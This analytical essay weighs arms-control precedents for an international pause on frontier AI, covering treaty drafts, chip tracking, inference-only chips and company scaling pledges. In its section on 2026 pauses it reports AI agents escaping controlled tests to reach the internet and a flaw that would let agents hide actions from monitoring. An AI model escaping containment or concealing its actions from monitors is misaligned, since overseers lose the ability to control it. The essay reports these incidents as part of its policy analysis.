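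Korzekwa concludes that public attitudes are strongest when regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk a fine and would also lose the trust of doctors and patients. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. He notes that opponents still cite disasters such as Fukushima decades later, but he is unsure whether the disasters caused the opposition or are just examples that opponents use.

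These technologies were valuable, so they answer the objection to Maas's list better than his own examples do. Korzekwa sees a different weakness in them, because most of the benefits might have gone to people who were not making the decision. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might have earned little more from them. He thinks the real incentive could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The cases therefore show that norms and regulation can block something valuable to society, but they are weaker evidence that these can restrain an actor that expects to keep most of the gains.

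### Bans agreed before deployment

Critics of an AI pause also object to the timing. Governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons only after the United States had destroyed two cities with them, whereas a pause on dangerous AI would have to come before a disaster. Governments have banned several other weapons before anyone used them, and these cases show that early bans are possible and when they are easiest to achieve.

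The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and no country is known to have done so. But orbiting bombs had few advantages over missiles on land or in submarines. They would have been expensive and hard to maintain, and they would have been in position over a given target only at certain times. The Soviet Union wanted to be able to attack from unexpected directions, and it deployed a missile designed to send its warhead partway round the Earth. The United States decided that this did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

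Countries now have more reason to break the ban, because armies and economies depend on satellites. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that could be placed in orbit to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids using or transferring lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. These weapons were closer to deployment than orbiting bombs were. China had advertised one for sale, and the American army had developed a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that October. But states gave up little, because lasers that dazzle temporarily remained legal.

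An older ban lost support as the weapon it covered became more useful. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. At the time, balloons drifted with the wind and could hardly hit anything. By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, powered airships were flying, and France, Germany and Russia declined to sign. Both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

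The timing objection is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it is reasonable for technologies that capable states expect to be valuable. A ban before deployment is easier in one respect, because no army unit or factory yet depends on the weapon, but its supporters have to persuade people without a demonstration of the harm. The 1967 ban is only a partial test of whether they can, because everyone already knew what a nuclear warhead could do. The effort to prevent mirror bacteria is a closer test, but it has only just begun.

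### What happened when the limits ended

The best evidence that an agreement caused restraint comes from cases where an actor gave up something it valued and could have done. By that standard, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is weak evidence, since his advisers expected little from the weapons. One way to find stronger cases is to look at what countries did once an agreement no longer bound them.

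Iran offers the clearest comparison. It kept to the limits of the 2015 deal until a year after the United States withdrew, then went far beyond them. Its government and its hostility to the United States changed much less than its nuclear programme did, so Iran's behaviour is not well explained by the National Institute for Public Policy's argument that hostile political goals, not agreements, drive the armaments of America's rivals. The deal worked partly because it gave Iran relief from sanctions, but that relief was part of the agreement.

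The United States also changed course soon after leaving treaties. It tested a formerly banned missile within weeks of the INF Treaty's end, and it began installing missile interceptors in Alaska in 2004, two years after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Both treaties had evidently prevented something it wanted to do. This method gives the clearest evidence of restraint in an agreement's last years, because governments tend to leave once they want what the agreement forbids. The INF Treaty also offers evidence from its beginning, since many of the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed were recently built.

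The Washington Naval Treaty is one of the stronger cases, despite the cheating. The United States, Britain and Japan cancelled or scrapped large warships already planned or under construction. The US Congress might have refused to pay for some of the American ships anyway, but Japan's later decision to leave the treaty and build larger battleships suggests that the limits had held it back.

The evidence on the Montreal Protocol varies by country. Downs and colleagues cite early research by Barrett and others suggesting that producers were already willing to make the first cuts in CFCs. Barrett later gave more credit to the trade penalties, which fits the case of South Korea, which gave up a growing CFC industry that it would probably have kept otherwise.

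The Washington, Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties all collapsed after a party decided it was better off without them, and the Iran deal broke down within four years. The Montreal Protocol has lasted, and it is the only one of the five that both penalized countries for staying out and paid poorer countries to join.

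## Could limits on AI be checked like limits on weapons?

Customs officers enforcing the Montreal Protocol could test the refrigerant in a refrigerator, but an inspector looking at a rack of AI chips cannot see whether they are running a model for customers or training a more powerful one. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore start with the chips themselves, which very few companies can make and which the largest training runs need in huge numbers. Critics reply that a limit on chips would weaken as algorithms improve, and that the United States and China want the technology too much to accept one.

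### How AI compares with nuclear and biological weapons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Like nuclear weapons, these models require scarce inputs, but as with biological weapons, peaceful work can easily hide dangerous work.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large plants; sensors detect most tests | Small laboratories that resemble vaccine work | Large data centres, but outsiders cannot see what they compute |
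| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Few, since cultures multiply | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Capable actors | Nine armed states; dozens more could build a bomb | Many states and some laboratories | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Vaccines and research | Uses in almost every industry |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide since Hiroshima | Wide | Disputed |
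| Speed of change | Slow | Faster since gene splicing | Very fast |

Governments accept intrusive inspections only when they fear the alternative more, so the dispute about AI's danger affects whether they would accept inspections of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Thirty-eight percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a remarkable share for any industry, but most respondents did not put the risk that high.

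The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that rivals' ability to control a dual-use technology depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and a close look at a widely used technology will also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Rivals can sometimes cope with one of these problems, but a technology with both falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal too much for the rivals to accept.

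A battleship passes the test easily because it is easy to tell from a civilian ship. An AI model seems to fail both parts, but a limit on training avoids some of the difficulty. If an agreement bans every training run above a certain size, inspectors need not work out whether a model is meant for a hospital or an army. They only have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and measure how large the training is. However, the ban also stops the hospital's model. Inspections could also still expose secrets, because the same data centres may serve banks, drug companies and defence ministries.

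### Why chips might be countable

The supply chain for the most advanced chips is unusually narrow. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips, much as exporters of nuclear technology control centrifuge parts.

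The size of frontier training also makes cheating harder. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A cheat would have to hide what the chips were doing for that whole time. Companies also leave records when they buy such expensive equipment, partly because they want to deduct the cost from their taxes. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, China would have more reason to worry about secret American training than the United States would have to worry about secret Chinese training.

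These advantages could disappear. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the option to restrain AI if chips become too hard to track. It recommends finding existing stockpiles, requiring new chips to report their location, and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing over the internet instead. That would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs can't be caught. The Berkeley professors concede that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on one computer.

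### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed draft treaty. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safely. The researchers think learning how could take decades.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. It would:

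- ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; and
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty's limits are strict enough to forbid training on a scale that companies have already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the outright ban. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would take about four years to reach that threshold,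 but only about two weeks to pass 10²² FLOP, where the approval requirement begins. The rule would therefore help enforce the ban much more than the approval requirement.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they would let a violator do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. To detect violations, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their own intelligence agencies. These checks are the weakest part of the plan. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspecting declared chips cannot reveal research in a secret data centre, and that the results could be used immediately in secret training.

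Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for each article of their proposed treaty. They model the preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the governing body on those of the INF Treaty and the START agreements. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning something that does not yet exist. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments could carry out such a measure, not that it would work. Even this is slightly overstated, because armies gave up little under the laser ban, and none of these treaties stopped companies from improving a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

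The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts by consensus. The council also approves challenge inspections, so each country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a three-quarters vote can stop one. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to fill such gaps, along with sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

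Another weakness is that breakout could be quick. The treaty lets monitored chips keep running existing models, so a government that left could quickly start using those chips for training. Scrapping the chips and the factories might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues thought this would cost too much. *AI Breakout Time* argues that a higher cap also shortens breakout time, because more capable models speed up work on their successors.

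### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would run finished models efficiently but leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Some might run only models that had passed a safety review. Others could have one approved model's architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) built into their circuits.

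The transition would be the delicate part, because governments would have to register nearly all existing training chips and check that nobody used them for training until replacements arrived. They would then retire the old chips, perhaps keeping some at internationally supervised sites for open scientific work. Nautilus reports that the pause might last ten years.

This design has two advantages over a treaty that leaves training chips in place. A government that changed its mind would take longer to break out, because it would have to build new chips before it could train new models. The economy would also keep the benefits of existing models. Chips tailored to a single model are unattractive now because a better model soon replaces that model, but they would make more sense if new models stopped appearing.

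The proposal depends on many conditions. Its supporters concede that governments might miss too many old chips, that factories would need strict monitoring, and that the companies owning the approved models could become monopolies. Fithian also says that the tools for checking existing chips are unfinished. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most technical and political effort into proving that chips are doing only inference. The main alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder but would let some training continue.

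### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a simpler proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and could read, but not alter, their internal messages and work records. The article argues that governments therefore need not wait years for chips that can prove what they are computing.

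Such inspectors could see things that chip monitoring misses, such as a plan to move a project elsewhere or a new training method. To hide a large project from them, many employees would have to lie consistently. But inspectors can examine only the companies a government has declared. Biopreparat would have remained secret under a system that sent inspectors only to declared weapons laboratories.

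Access this broad also raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The INF inspectors stayed at the factory gate, but Whole-Lab Inspection would let a Chinese inspector read the correspondence of a company whose models can find flaws in American computer systems. An American inspector would have the same access in Beijing. Each government would have to assume that some inspectors were spies, as some were in Iraq. Neutral auditors might reduce the risk, but each government would have to trust them with secrets the other wants.

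Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies less on trust in people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and that software on the chips would eventually let either China or the United States halt them at any time. In response to some readers' objection that this would require a global surveillance state, the article argues that American regulators already track medicines such as Xanax in much the same way without a police state. The comparison works for registering chips but not for halting them, because drug tracking does not let a foreign government shut down American pharmacies.

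### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose a treaty caps training at a fixed number of operations, and better algorithms let the same computing power do *g* times as much each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap does as much as a larger run would have done at the start:

*equivalent size = cap × gᵗ*

If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a training run at the cap can do 9 times as much after two years, or 36 times as much if they improve 6-fold a year. To keep the limit equally strict, negotiators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ or 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, respectively. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with four times the compute allowed under the draft treaty's cap, and with 3-fold yearly improvement, a lawful run could match it after about 15 months.

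The same arithmetic applies to hiding a training run. If a run takes 100,000 chips today, the table shows how many chips someone would need to repeat it in the same number of months.

| Years from now | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |

Repeating an old training run would not advance the frontier, but it would let many more actors reach it. If the number of chips needed for a given run fell 3-fold each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a ten-year hardwired pause would need about two by the end. That result is a reason to doubt that the trend could last so long, but even a much slower decline would cause trouble.

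Scher and colleagues take their 3-fold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold gain in efficiency each year. After two years, the same cap would allow the equivalent of 3 to 28 times as much computing. A 6-fold rate is just above that range, but it is plausible if AI systems take over more of the research.

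Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credited a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, or about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty's members might get little warning of the next such invention. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in very large models, and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If so, a cap strict enough to keep models small would weaken more slowly than the average suggests. A pause could slow the trend further, because researchers usually test new methods with large experiments.

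A cap on training can also miss capabilities gained afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its owner uses more computing power to run it. The model can try a problem many times, reason for longer or work alongside copies of itself. This is a particular problem for the hardwired pause, which would make chips designed for efficient inference widespread.

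Computing power may keep growing even while everyone complies with a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree terms in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. As each side adds chips, a secret project could match the best existing models sooner, even though those models have not improved. In the model, cooperation lasts only until month 31.8 of the planned 60 if the cost of monitoring is halved, and is unsustainable from the start if the cost is doubled. The exact month depends on invented payoffs, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. It favours the hardwired pause, which would stop the supply of training chips from growing.

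A treaty could lower its cap every year, as Scher and colleagues allow, but each cut would restrict more laboratories and require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. Uranium does not pose this problem because the amount that counts as a significant quantity does not change from year to year.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the comparison with weapons is wrong from the outset. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Arms control counts objects and caps their number, they argue, whereas AI is a general capability that raises a country's power in everything from commerce to war. A single model might draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email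 campaign at noon, and an inspector would find the same equipment both times. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.)

Dodge and Hochberg also expect a treaty to restrain the United States but not China. In their view, American courts would enforce it on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in advanced chips and models, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They compare this with the Soviet record on treaties and with German rearmament, which breached the Treaty of Versailles and which other countries knew about but did not punish. They add that Eisenhower's programme to share peaceful nuclear technology helped some countries towards the bomb. That precedent raises a problem for Scher and colleagues, who would reward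 reluctant countries for joining by giving them access to AI infrastructure.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent, and to develop AI as fast as possible, rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

The argument about models is strong, but it is weaker against limits on large training runs, which depend on counting chips. Dodge and Hochberg say that none of the inputs to AI is suited to inspections or ceilings, yet the export controls they favour also require governments to know where the chips are. Their evidence of leaks weakens the case for both export controls and a treaty, since smugglers could defeat either. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips,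 and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. A treaty would at least give China a reason to help catch smugglers, provided that it wanted the treaty to work. Dodge and Hochberg are certain it would not, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that such certainty is sometimes justified.

Another objection is that AI inspectors would have to invent their methods while the technology was changing. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Advocates of AI treaties admire the INF Treaty's inspections, but these came 15 years after the first superpower limits and more than 40 years after the Baruch Plan. Engineers also had a physical object to measure, and it changed little during the negotiations. AI Frontiers answers that people with access to a laboratory do not need new methods. That could make a short slowdown possible soon,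 but it does not provide a reliable way to look for undeclared laboratories.

Knowledge of AI has also spread further than knowledge of nuclear weapons had in 1946. Many training methods are public, and developers such as DeepSeek have released model weights that anyone can copy. Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies were offering DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release. Nobody can recall those copies, so a treaty could limit only what people do next. The spread of knowledge matters less while frontier training needs 100,000 chips, just as a published bomb design is of little use without plutonium, but every improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed.

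Other critics cite the nuclear record. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that the number of nuclear states has grown since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American power for most of the restraint other countries showed. Three of the four newer nuclear states never joined the treaty, so the growth is evidence of the danger of holdouts more than of members breaking their promises. But if American power was the main reason for restraint, an AI treaty would need it too, and the United States has far less power over China than it had over South Korea or Taiwan.

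Some critics accept the danger but still reject a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and its benefits are large. Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks safety probably requires an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and arms control precedents can't answer that question.

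### Why a rival might refuse to freeze second place

A pause can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Soviet leaders thought the Baruch Plan would do this, and smaller AI companies now make the same complaint about an AI pause. In New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He argues that if everyone stopped, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market.

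How far this applies to China depends on what an agreement freezes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American companies could keep using models they had already trained far above the cap, while Chinese companies could not lawfully train models to match them. A cap set above today's best models would let China catch up before it had to stop, but it would also allow more dangerous systems and require the United States to give up its lead. The countries could also share access to the best approved models, though China would then depend on an American product that the US government might withdraw.

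China might also lose less from a freeze than its leaders fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, from published ideas, and from methods already tested by others. If the leading American developers stopped, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, estimating that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

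The legal scholar Peter Salib has proposed using trade pressure on a rival that refuses to limit AI. The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties are some evidence that this can work. It would work on China only if its leaders valued the lost trade more than the lead they hoped to gain in AI, and that lead is much more to give up than what South Korea gave up over refrigerants. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earths, since it refines most of the world's supply and chipmakers need them. Trade pressure therefore seems more likely to bring in smaller countries after the United States and China have agreed than to make either of them agree.

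### How a pause would end

A rival will also want to know when it could resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the termination terms of agreements including the Washington Naval Treaty, START and the Montreal Protocol. None specified conditions for ending the agreement once its purpose was fulfilled. The terms mostly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. This omission mattered less for treaties that nobody expected to become unnecessary, but most advocates of an AI pause want the technology eventually.

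Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once safety researchers have a record of success lasting years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. Finke explains why such conditions are hard to write. A condition should track the real danger, but the more closely it does, the more people can dispute whether it has been met. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording without reducing the risk. An expert council could judge the evidence, but a government might disagree with the council or resent its power.

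A fixed end date is much easier to verify, but developers would also know when to have their chips and staff ready, so the restart could be a sudden race. Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits last for a fixed period and an organisation founded at the start works out the conditions for what follows. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. In his example, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the members would have time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six. The notice period would offer less protection against a member that already had idle training chips, because that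 member could prepare in secret and start training as soon as the notice expired.

Finke's plan resembles the gene-splicing pause of 1974, which also left the next step to a later decision. But those biologists mostly wanted to resume the same work and only had to agree on laboratory safety rules. American and Chinese officials might spend years discussing what counts as safe while each suspected the other of wanting to delay. If the limits lapsed without an agreement, either government could end the pause by refusing every proposal. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can change nothing without consensus, so the limits would stay in place and a government that wanted to resume would have to withdraw or cheat.

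## How far have AI companies and governments restrained themselves?

No government has agreed to limit frontier AI, but some companies have halted parts of their own work. The earlier cases suggest that a restraint counts for more if it specifies what must stop, covers everyone able to do it, lets outsiders verify compliance, penalizes violations and sets out how the work can resume. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped specific work for days or weeks in 2026, which no laboratory had done when asked to in 2023. But they decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and their competitors carried on. The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but have not accepted any limit on it.

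### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, who would use the time to write common safety rules with independent experts. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. As written, the proposal met most of the five conditions, but the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, and a laboratory that ignored it would lose nothing.

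The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave four examples of things society had already paused: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Cloning is the strongest example. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and no confirmed birth of a cloned person has followed. But cloned animals often died or were unhealthy, so few people wanted to try it on humans. The American halt to gain-of-function research covered only federal money, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos despite the rule against it. Eugenics hardly fits, because governments sterilised people for decades before they gave it up. Large companies were not competing to sell any of these to hundreds of millions of customers.

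No laboratory paused after the letter. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In July, Anthropic released a new model and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but a weaker one to the signatories' other aim of establishing common rules and outside audits, which take a long time to set up.

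### Promises to pause later

Companies instead promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels according to the harm they could do and set protections for each level. If a model was about to reach a level whose protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and one leading Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each company set its own threshold, and nobody could enforce the promises.

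Companies soon made these promises depend on what their competitors did. From October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and not to add meaningfully to the danger of severe harm.

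In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Its new policy requires a pause only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

The argument assumes that AI development is an assurance game, in which holding back is worthwhile only if the others do too. Some states attached similar conditions to the Geneva Protocol, but soldiers would notice a gas attack, whereas a company has to guess how good its rival's safeguards are. The AI companies' clauses also offer rivals nothing in return for being careful. OpenAI says what it may do if another company is reckless, but it does not promise to slow down if the others do.

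Companies have faced little penalty for breaking such promises. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its published safety framework. However, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework for this law that is separate from its main policy. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its main policy in February.

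### What stopped in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of controlled tests or training and interfered with outside systems. The companies halted some of their work in response, and in November Anthropic announced a further delay.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
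| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests by outside firms; riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI used the August pause to move resources to safety. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent, which is substantial for a company short of chips.

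In September OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and restarted training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

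These pauses were specific and real, but short. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months, so 11 days is less than a tenth of that time. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because it could hardly keep running agents it could not contain. The pauses were more like a factory halting a production line after an accident than the biologists' decision in 1974, when scientists in competing laboratories stopped before anyone had been harmed.

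### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is closer to that precautionary kind. Amodei said no incident had caused it and that it gave the company time to improve the next model's security and alignment (how well the model follows its developers' intentions). Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

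Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not hold up the products it was selling that quarter. The post concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because it described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The public cannot check either date, but METR's staff now work inside Anthropic and may be able to tell whether the training has begun. Anthropic alone decides whether it is ready to resume, and it has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

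### The call to slow down

Employees of AI companies had also asked governments to control the speed of frontier development, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises Fist and Khan's assessment of the letter for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI development.

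Amodei thought it already had. In his September essay he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. This and the summer's incidents had convinced him that developers should slow down. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- each frontier company would give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's;
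- companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress; and
- democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He preferred checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of its safety before going further, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. Checkpoints would specify how developers could resume, which most earlier promises had left vague. His second step raises a legal problem that the biologists of 1974 did not have, because companies that agree with competitors to hold back may break competition law. Governments might have to grant them exemptions.

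Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). His version would restrict sales but not the development that comes before them, and Amodei's fear of AI that improves itself is mainly about that stage.

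### Have the evaluators arrived?

Amodei put evaluators first because they could verify any later promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison makes the evaluators sound more independent than they are, since bank supervisors work for a regulator, while AI companies choose their own evaluators.

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the companies they examine. The same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm as Anthropic's first partner for such evaluations. Accenture already had a joint business with Anthropic to sell its Claude models to companies, which is hard to reconcile with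 the condition on other business.

The companies then argued with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over reports, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

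Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). METR has since reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a finding that bears directly on Amodei's case for slowing down.

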